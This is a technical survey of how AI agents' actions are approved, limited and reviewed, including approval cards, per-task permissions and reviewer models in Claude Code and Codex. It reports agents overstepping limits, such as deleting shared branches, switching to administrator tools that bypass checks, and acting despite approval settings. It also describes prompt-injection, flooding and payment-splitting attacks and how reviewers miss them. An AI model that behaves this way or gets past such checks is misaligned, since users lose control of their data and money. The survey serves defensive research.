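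This is harder in a web browser, where the agent may supply only a click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out what the click would do from the page's underlying structure. It finds the button the agent is about to press and reads the form behind it, including hidden fields. It then shows the form's destination, recipient and amount in the browser's own frame, which the web page can't alter. It also compares these details with the user's instruction and adds a warning if, for example, the user never mentioned the recipient. The default answer is "Deny".

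In one scenario, a button labelled "Save draft" sends a money transfer. An ordinary confirmation takes its text from the button, so it displays a question about saving a draft. The approval card instead shows a transfer, the recipient's address and the amount. Just before the form leaves the browser, the program rereads the critical fields and stops if they differ from what the user approved. This check covers only a few fields, mainly the recipient and the amount, whereas a digest would cover the whole call.

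Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Over 293 trials with several models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without an approval step, 72% with an ordinary confirmation, and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without it.

The zero depends heavily on how the researchers simulated the approver. In the trials with the card, a program rejected every action that carried a high-risk warning. In the trials with an ordinary confirmation, it rejected an action only if the visible label named something alarming that the user hadn't asked for. The final comparison, not a warning, stopped an attack in which the page showed the right recipient for approval and swapped it afterwards. Together, the warnings and the final comparison covered the attacks in the test, but the trials didn't measure how a person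 would respond. The card also appeared an average of 0.94 times per legitimate task. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that people who get used to such prompts would be less reliable, and propose a study with human participants.

### Order, batches and cancellation

Several requests may wait in a queue at once, and people can answer them in any order. Suppose the agent asks to copy the refund records to an archive and, separately, to delete the folder that holds them. Both requests are sensible, but if the head of operations approves the deletion first, or approves it after the copy request has expired, the company loses the records.

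One remedy is to present both steps as a single plan that stops if any step fails. Another is a rule that permits the deletion only when the state shows that the copy succeeded. Fatmi's log keeps each organisation's decisions in order and links those that depend on each other. But permission to copy doesn't prove that the copy worked, so the copying tool also has to report its result to the state.

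An approved action may be unnecessary by the time it runs. While the deletion waits, the agent might free enough space by compressing other logs. Either the agent or the engineer should then be able to cancel the request. The queue has to change a request's status in one indivisible step, so that the request can't be both "cancelled" and "running". Fatmi lets operators revoke a permit before the action runs, but revoking it afterwards undoes nothing. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a runtime for agents on a user's own computer. They list confirmation and cancellation as protections against irreversible effects, but offer cancellation only where it is supported.

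Batches are also hard for the approver to review. If the agent wants to delete 40 folders, the queue can show 40 cards, which few people will read carefully, or one card with 40 lines, where a single bad line is easy to miss. Pan and Hou's system raises the risk level for large batches, but an agent could avoid the increase by splitting the work into smaller requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an attack that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded when the policy checked each payment separately, but never when it also counted recent payments together. Their default policy requires a new approval once a user's actions within ten minutes reach five or total $200.

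To reduce the number of cards, an approver can tick a box that allows similar actions in future. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed, only the amount (up to a cap) and short free text may vary, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses. They tested this option against an attack that tries to redirect an approved action to a new recipient. It cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for a simulated approver who reads the card but misses some details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% for one who often approves without reading, because each careless approval also covered later actions.

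### Who may approve

A queue separates duties only if it checks that the person who approved an action isn't the person who asked for it. Azure SRE Agent apparently doesn't make this check. In terms of Fatmi's decision function, the company needs a rule that permits an action only if the state holds an approval from someone other than the requester. The rule has to count the person who set the task as the requester. The agent submits every request, so if the rule counted the agent as the requester, people could approve actions they had asked for themselves.

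Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. The second question added no protection because the same person answered it.

One person usually owns a personal agent, sets its tasks and approves its actions. Approval can still catch the agent's mistakes or an injected instruction, but it can't protect owners from their own bad decisions. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues and by Irshad and colleagues, users approve the actions of their own agents, so the results provide little evidence about whether an administrator would stop a colleague's bad request.

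For the most dangerous actions, a company can require approval from two people. Both sign the same digest of the request, and the policy counts distinct signers other than the requester. If the request changes after the first signature, the digest changes and both people have to decide again. This is a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock.

If each of two approvers misses one dangerous request in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But their mistakes are probably related, since they read the same card and the second may approve because the first did. The queue can hide the first answer until the second person has decided, but an omission on the card will still mislead both. Two-person approval also requires two administrators available at night, so it makes sense only for a few actions, such as deleting data that has no backup.

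### Testing effect-bound approval

Kodathala and colleagues published the most thorough test of these ideas in October 2026. They call their design "effect-bound approval" because the user signs the full effect of a call. They checked it with formal proofs and then with simulated attacks.

For the proofs they used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol over an unlimited number of sessions. The imagined attacker controls the agent completely, writes all its explanations and sees everything the gateway sends it. Tamarin verified that an action runs only if the user approved that action, provided that three assumptions hold:

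- The approver decides from the gateway's card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the rightful owner can register the phone that signs approvals.
- The page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs, since the signing hardware doesn't display the action itself.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. A separate proof that each approval leads to at most one execution needed none of them. All 53 statements they checked came out as expected, including the ones they expected to be false. The proofs cover a model of the protocol, so they can't rule out faults in the gateway's code or show that people will read the card.

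The researchers then ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. Four kinds of attack took place after approval, such as changing the arguments or reusing an old approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never against the full design.

Another experiment tested what happens when the agent lies about its request. It used 609 combinations of a legitimate task and an injected one from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. When the agent wrote the approval card, 54% of attacks succeeded. When the gateway wrote it and the approver compared it with the task, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. But when the approver trusted the agent's explanation, 54% succeeded even with the gateway's card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%. The proof's assumption about the approver therefore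 makes a large difference in practice, and hiding the explanation seems a sensible default.

The phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared their design with one that showed the same trustworthy card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because one version offered permission for similar actions. However, no attack in the experiments took over the machine's display, the main danger a separate phone guards against. A company could reasonably start with a trustworthy card on the agent's machine and add phones where it fears an attacker may control that machine, or where it needs a signature to show an auditor.

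The design did much worse against floods, in which an agent keeps sending requests until someone approves one. These attacks always succeeded when the gateway had no limits, and succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time when it had them. The default limits allowed one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and locked out the agent after three refusals. But each remaining request gave the approver another chance to make a mistake, and binding can't help once someone has approved the harmful action itself. In the audit of existing runtimes, none of the seven mechanisms testable for floods limited the number of requests within a run.

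The design caused little trouble on ordinary tasks. Simulated users completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. The researchers stress that they had no human participants. They chose the simulated approvers' error rates themselves, so the figures, especially those for floods, could be much better or worse with real people.

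## Permissions set for each task

A company can prevent many approval requests by giving the agent only the permissions it needs for the current task and revoking them afterwards.

Supporters of this approach argue that a standing role is always too broad for an agent, which needs only a few of the role's permissions, and only briefly. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, defines 15 permissions for agents at an imaginary software company and finds that a typical task needs only two to four of them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. One common access token lets a coding assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only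 tools.

Attackers can use permissions that an agent has but doesn't need for its current task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that only allowed reading the public repository would have prevented this. But it would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build, because that requires writing code.

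### What clearing the disk requires

Suppose the night engineer again asks the agent to free space on the payments server. The table compares the commander's role with what this task needs.

| Permission | Commander's role | Needed to clear the disk | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Any log, at any time | Logs on the payments server, for half an hour | All other logs and times |
| Query database | Any query, at any time | None | All of it |
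| Delete files | May request any deletion | Files over 30 days old in /logs/payments/2025, once | All other deletions |
| Restart service | May request | None | All of it |
| Run shell command | May request | None | All of it |
| Change permissions | None, because of the company's ceiling | None | None |

The role covers five tools, and the task needs only a small part of two of them. If something a stranger wrote in the logs misleads the model, an agent with the full role can immediately query the database and submit a shell command for the administrator's approval, but an agent with only the task's permissions can do neither.

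However, nobody knows which folder is full until the agent has read the logs, so the host can't set the deletion permission at the start of the task. A narrow permission limits the damage to one folder, but that folder may still contain refund records, so someone has to know which files in it matter.

Surapani and colleagues list several ways to narrow an agent's access. A designer can limit which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict the arguments of a call, cap the amount of data that comes back, and limit the authority the agent passes to a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the work).

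### Rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules, which can differ for each task. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the permitted recipients of an email. The process has four steps:

1. A developer wraps the agent's tools in Progent's checking code and adds general rules for all tasks.
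2. When a user makes a request, a model can write further rules for that request.
3. Ordinary code checks each call before it runs. If the rules forbid the call, they can also specify what happens instead.
4. After a tool returns its result, a model judges whether the task now needs different rules and, if so, writes them.

For the full disk, the rules might be:

- Allow reading logs if the server is the payments server.
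- Allow deletion if the folder is /logs/payments/2025 and the files are over 30 days old.
- Forbid everything else.

The system couldn't write the deletion rule until step 4, after the logs had shown which folder was full. But those logs may contain an attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this text could lead the model to relax a restriction. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent tightens an agent's rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them. This prevents the attacker's text from loosening a rule by itself, but an approver must again judge the new rule.

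Another solution is to set the limit before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents with a system called CapScope, which predicts the permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. The host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that ceiling. But an early prediction can't name a folder the agent hasn't found yet, so the ceiling would have to allow deletion in every log folder or in none.

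### Permissions on resources

If several tools can reach the same data, a company has to write a rule for each of them. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the data instead. A permission in their framework is a pair of a resource and an action, for example:

(Directory(logs)::Directory(payments)::Directory(2025), write)

Each application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission on one node covers everything beneath it. The application's developers decide what each action means, but "write" usually includes deletion.

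The application also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The difference function takes what a call needs and what the agent holds, and returns whatever is still missing. AC4A subtracts each permission the agent holds, one after another, and lets the call run only if nothing remains. Suppose the agent may write to the 2025 folder and tries to delete the logs for 2024 and 2025:

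needed = {2024 logs, 2025 logs}

remaining = {2024 logs, 2025 logs} − {2025 logs} = {2024 logs}

AC4A refuses the call, and its dashboard shows the user that the permission for 2024 is missing.

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources, and before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides the parts it may not use. Parts without an entry in the file stay visible, so if a website changes its layout, an outdated file could expose information that used to be hidden.

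Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking involving a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the calendar for June 2026 couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. It could book a flight only after the user granted permission for that flight, and it needed a further permission to read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and didn't measure attack success or task completion, so the demonstration shows only that the checks work as designed.

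The AC4A paper describes the upkeep of these functions and files as the system's most serious practical limitation. AC4A also keeps each permission until someone removes it, so if a user lets an agent change one event on a certain date, the agent could later delete a different event on that date.

### The smallest sufficient set

Different sets of permissions may be enough for the same task. In 2025, Jinhao Zhu and colleagues proposed MiniScope, a framework that chooses between them. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), MiniScope finds the smallest set of privileges the agent needs by using an integer linear program, a standard method for making yes-or-no choices that minimise a total. The permissions are OAuth scopes, and a broad scope can contain narrower ones.

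In a simple form, a problem of this kind looks like this:

minimise Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ over all scopes *s*

subject to Σ *x*ₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes that allow operation *m*, for every operation *m* in the task

with each *x*ₛ equal to 0 or 1

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if the system grants scope *s*, and *c*ₛ is the cost someone has assigned to it. The solver's choice depends on these costs. To clear the disk, the agent has to read logs and delete old ones. Suppose "read logs" costs 1, "delete old logs" costs 3, and "manage server", which allows both operations and much else, costs 9. The solver chooses the two narrow scopes, which cost 4 together. But if every scope costs 1, it chooses "manage server", because one scope then costs less than two.

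Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. One scope might cover every log on the payments server, and another might cover payment logs on every server. Either is enough for the task, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope chooses between such scopes by cost and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. In such cases, whoever sets the costs decides which data the agent can see.

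### Predicting what a task needs

Noyan proposes to combine a role with a prediction for each task. The agent receives the permissions that remain after three steps:

granted = (role's ceiling ∩ permissions predicted for the task) − forbidden combinations

The ceiling comes from the user's department. A classifier, a separate model from the agent, then reads the user's request and predicts which of the 15 permissions it needs. An engineer's agent summarising one page of internal documentation gets permission only to read documentation, although the department's ceiling allows twelve other tools. Finally, a filter removes dangerous combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database may not also send email outside the company or make web requests, because a planted instruction could otherwise make it send out private data.

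Each permission belongs to one of three risk tiers. By default, the system denies Tier 1 permissions, such as proposing a change to the company's code. It grants Tier 2 permissions, such as exporting a file, if there is a justification. It grants Tier 3 permissions, such as reading a file that the user has uploaded, by default. The classifier has to be more confident before the system grants a riskier permission.

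The classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't use that reasoning to get more permissions. An attacker who can change the task description might still cause the classifier to predict more permissions than the task needs, but the agent would receive at most the maximum permissions for its role, without the forbidden combinations.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the scheme against attacks. The published work consists of 600 invented tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs. One model call wrote the tasks and a separate call labelled them, so that the labels would reflect what each task required rather than its wording. Noyan then labelled 60 tasks independently and reviewed the disagreements. After the review, the model's labels included unnecessary permissions at a rate of 0.2% and omitted necessary ones at a rate of 4.4%. Noyan both wrote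 the comparison labels and settled the disagreements, so the true error rates may be higher.

The prediction also uses only the initial request. An agent investigating an alert may at first need only to read a ticket, but later need to read a repository and run code. Noyan acknowledges that the system must either interrupt such work or grant more permissions than the request seems to need.

### Showing tools only when the agent may use them

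*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that updates the list of tools the model can see as needs change. At each step, the system keeps a set of established facts. A tool that can do harm appears only if it is on a minimal path to the goal, its inputs are ready, and the facts include the authorisation it requires. In the disk-space task, the deletion tool would stay hidden until the agent had found the folder and the administrator had confirmed it.

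Iyer and Babu tested this on RiskGate, a simulated benchmark. The method stopped all unauthorised exposure of risky tools and every risky tool call that planted instructions were meant to trigger. Agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection collapsed when a planted instruction could forge an authorisation. Authorisation must therefore come from a trusted check, such as the administrator's confirmation, and never from text the agent has read. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments, so once the deletion tool is visible, the agent could use it on the wrong folder.

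### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Excess permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 544 scenarios in areas such as coding, healthcare and government. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any one of the six could complete the task.

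Parkinson and colleagues correctly cite the result that six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. This count includes agents that switched to a higher-privilege tool after an error while they still had an untried lower-privilege tool, so it doesn't show how often the models chose the higher-privilege tool first. In the simulation, each lower-privilege tool failed the first time with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked if the agent tried it again. The higher-privilege tools always worked the first time.

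GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool at once in only 5 scenarios, but these errors led it to switch to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Rates ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In one example, a small model had to enrol a student in a course. The normal enrolment tool returned an error message with an instruction to retry, but the model instead used an administrator's tool that skipped all the checks. Real services probably fail less often, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use, but an agent that repairs faults will meet many errors.

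Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **General safety training.** A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a second model, the latter rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.
- **Instructions.** The researchers told models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced the problem, but it worked less well after a tool had failed.
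- **Training on privilege.** They trained models on 1,994 examples of careful tool use and then by trial and error. A model earned a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and lost 1 for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

Training helps, but an agent that still chooses wrongly in a quarter of cases needs an enforcement point. The tests can't show whether the trained models had become too cautious, because no scenario required a powerful tool.

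### Making privilege a cost

Parkinson and colleagues suspect that agents choose badly partly because nothing tells them what their choices cost in privilege. Under their proposal, "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within limits that its owner has set. Each loan uses up a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses and can return a permission early to save money. The price per minute is:

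cost = *s* × Σ *h* × *w*

The sum runs over all borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. The value of *s* is 1.5 if the session has involved one of these and 3 if it has involved two. The system refuses any permission that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

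In one example, an agent that has read public issues has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access also lets the agent change things, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A careful agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, and then returns both permissions, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

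In a simulated attack, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The system refuses the request to publish the code because it would complete the forbidden combination. The budget limits how much access the agent can hold and for how long, but it can't replace a ban on such combinations because a secret can leak in seconds.

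These figures come from an illustrative simulation whose parameters the researchers chose. Nobody has yet shown that an agent would respond to these prices. If an agent ignored them, the limits would still hold, but the agent would run out of budget more often and need its owner's help.

### Who writes the policy?

The main objection to all these systems is that someone has to decide what each task needs. A company can write a few roles and review them once a year, but it can't write a policy by hand for every request. If users write the rules, they have to learn a notation or answer many questions, and tired users tend to grant too much. If a model writes them, it can misread the task or follow a planted instruction.

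Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ between users. They found that researchers mainly pursued three aims. Twelve systems kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed their rules in a formal notation, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, without relying on a model to judge whether a call broke them. No system fully combined all three.

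Their classification shows what three of the systems gave up:

| System | How the user states the policy | How the system obtains its rules | What enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Structured rules | Uses the user's rules as written | Ordinary code |
| MiniScope | Choices from a list | Translates the choices by a fixed procedure | Ordinary code |
| AC4A | Plain language or choices from a list | A model predicts or translates them, or the user chooses them directly | Functions from each application |

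Progent enforces formal rules deterministically, but users have to either write the rules themselves or let a model write them, which takes less effort but brings back the model's mistakes. AC4A came close to combining all three aims, but it lacks a full formal definition, and an application's functions could rely on a model.

Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they usually either asked the user constantly or relied on a model whose decisions the user could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval for every action its permissions covered, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users switch a model reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once. Anthropic's Claude let users set an action to "Needs approval", but it still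 created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

The commercial agents did better at letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly allowed this.

Leaving the policy to developers doesn't solve the problem either. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. It found that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, took actions beyond what the user's task required.

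Noyan's experience suggests that a company could improve its policy by checking it against past requests. The first policy for Noyan's imaginary company left out permissions that 46 invented tasks needed. Most of these tasks were reasonable. For example, the policy had not let the finance department's agents use the issue tracker. After Noyan corrected the policy and generated the tasks again, only three needed permissions it lacked.

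Per-task permissions work best as an addition to roles. For a recurring job, such as clearing old logs, someone can write the permissions once and reuse them. For an unfamiliar task, a model can propose the permissions, with the requester's role as the upper limit in case the proposal is wrong.

### The cost of wrong refusals

A narrow policy will sometimes refuse an action that the task needs. Even a low error rate can interrupt many tasks, because a single missing permission may be enough to stop the work. Suppose a task needs *k* permissions and the system wrongly withholds each one with probability *u*, independently of the others:

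share of tasks interrupted = 1 − (1 − *u*)ᵏ

With the 4.4% rate from Noyan's labels and three permissions per task, this gives 1 − 0.956³, or about 13%. On the payments server, such a refusal could leave the disk full overnight.

Users may respond to wrong refusals by granting far more than necessary. AC4A lets them choose what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around the refusal, or let a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called "YOLO", a model grants whatever is missing and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log of what the agent received. Wrong refusals could also push an agent towards a more powerful tool if it still has one. Temporary errors had this effect in experiments by Yang and colleagues, which didn't include refusals.

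Surapani and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging these systems, and recommend measuring wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. To collect such figures cautiously, Noyan suggests that a company let the agent use all the permissions in its role while the system records each call that the narrower policy would have refused. The company can then correct the policy before it interrupts real work, but until the company enforces the policy, an attacker can still misuse every permission in the role.

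## A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model reads each proposed action alongside the user's request, so it can try to judge whether the user wanted that action, which a policy written before the task can't settle. Two coding agents now offer this: Anthropic's Claude Code in auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex through Auto-review.

### Judging what the user meant

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for exactly that deletion, so a fixed rule that always allows or always forbids it would get one of the two cases wrong.

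Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may misunderstand what the action affects, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. The company tuned its reviewer to the first two, for which it has examples, but a block stops the action whatever the cause.

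A person could make the same judgement, but the work would stop each time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's argument that these interruptions are themselves a security risk. Users who tire of them turn off the limits, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. The paper also explains that the agent shouldn't review itself, because its training rewards finishing the task and so it tends to treat an approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has only one decision to make, and engineers can test and improve it separately from the agent.

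Using a second model as reviewer makes permission depend on a language model again, which fixed roles were meant to avoid. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review trades the predictability of traditional security systems for flexibility. Both companies therefore keep fixed rules and use the reviewer only for actions those rules leave open.

### From proposed action to decision

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through up to six steps:

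1. **Fixed rules.** A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule normally sends it to the user. A narrow "allow" rule, such as one for a particular test command, lets it run without review. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code.
2. **Low-risk actions.** The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit most files in the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect the changes later.
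3. **Fast filter.** Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter blocks the action, the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons through it before answering. This is slower and costs more, but it clears most false alarms.
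5. **Return to the agent.** If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block.
6. **Return to the user.** After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer judges an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

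According to Anthropic, the reviewer applies its own rules in a fixed order. Hard refusals come first, and no instruction from the user can override them. By default they cover sending private data to outsiders. Soft refusals cover destructive actions such as production deployments or overwriting a repository's history. An exception in the settings or a user message describing the exact action can override a soft refusal. For example, an instruction to overwrite the history of a named branch is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't. An approval normally covers one action.

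Suppose the night engineer asks such an agent to free some space on the payments server, and it proposes to delete the folder of old logs. The reviewer should refuse, because the deletion is irreversible and the engineer never mentioned the folder. If the engineer then tells the agent to delete that folder, the reviewer can allow it. But the reviewer has checked only that the engineer wanted the deletion, not that the engineer had the right to order it. A company that reserves such decisions for an administrator still needs a fixed rule or a queue. Similarly, a developer can override an organisation's soft refusal by adding an exception. Anthropic recommends deny rules for anything that must never run.

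### What the reviewer doesn't see

The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its tools. Without the agent's messages, the agent can't mislead the reviewer by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. Without the tool results, text planted in a web page or log can't reach the reviewer directly. If such text causes the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer sees only the attempt, which the user never requested.

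In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because its input didn't include the request.

On the payments server, this protection can hide evidence the reviewer needs. The agent may have listed the folder and seen refund records among the logs, but the reviewer never sees that list. If the engineer has named the folder, the reviewer has little reason to refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or invented it.

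Anthropic has since given the reviewer some information that doesn't depend on the agent's account. According to *Permission modes*, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that might discard it, and shows the reviewer the result. The reviewer also reads the project's file of standing instructions, so anyone who can edit that file has some influence over the reviewer.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them first. If it finds something that looks like an injected instruction, it adds a warning for the agent. An attack then has to get past this scan, persuade the agent despite any warning, and produce an action that the reviewer accepts.

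### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The other two sets were 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
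| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. A company willing to have about one in twelve harmless calls blocked could use only the fast filter and keep its lower miss rate.

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because it comes from real mistakes, but it is also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

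In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors weaken the main argument for a reviewer model, which is that it can judge what the user authorised and fixed rules can't.

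Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. In the company's later study, however, most paid testers missed a planted dangerous command.

### What a block means when danger is rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds as if nearly every block must be justified. But harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones, so even a small share of them can outnumber the real catches. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

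share of blocks that are true catches = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 harmless. With a 17% miss rate, the reviewer blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, it also blocks about 400 harmless ones. Only 83 of its 483 blocks, or about one in six, are true catches. The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

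| Dangerous actions | Caught per 100,000 actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | True catches among all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

A reviewer whose blocks are mostly mistaken can still be useful. In the middle row, it reduces the number of dangerous actions that run from 100 to 17. A false alarm also does little harm if the agent can continue another way, and Anthropic says it usually results in one retry. But users who see many mistaken blocks may start overriding all of them.

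Letting the agent try again after a refusal also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action past the reviewer. If each of three dangerous attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the reviewer will probably judge similar actions alike, but the added risk from repeated attempts is why auto mode limits the number of refusals.

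### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that answers most approval requests in place of the user. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and actions inside it run without review.

This reviewer sees more than Anthropic's does. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action that needs approval. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. On the payments server, it might notice the refund records in the folder listing, but it might also read the sentence a stranger planted in the logs.

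When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and must find a much safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says the proportions depend on the work and on how the user set up the sandbox.

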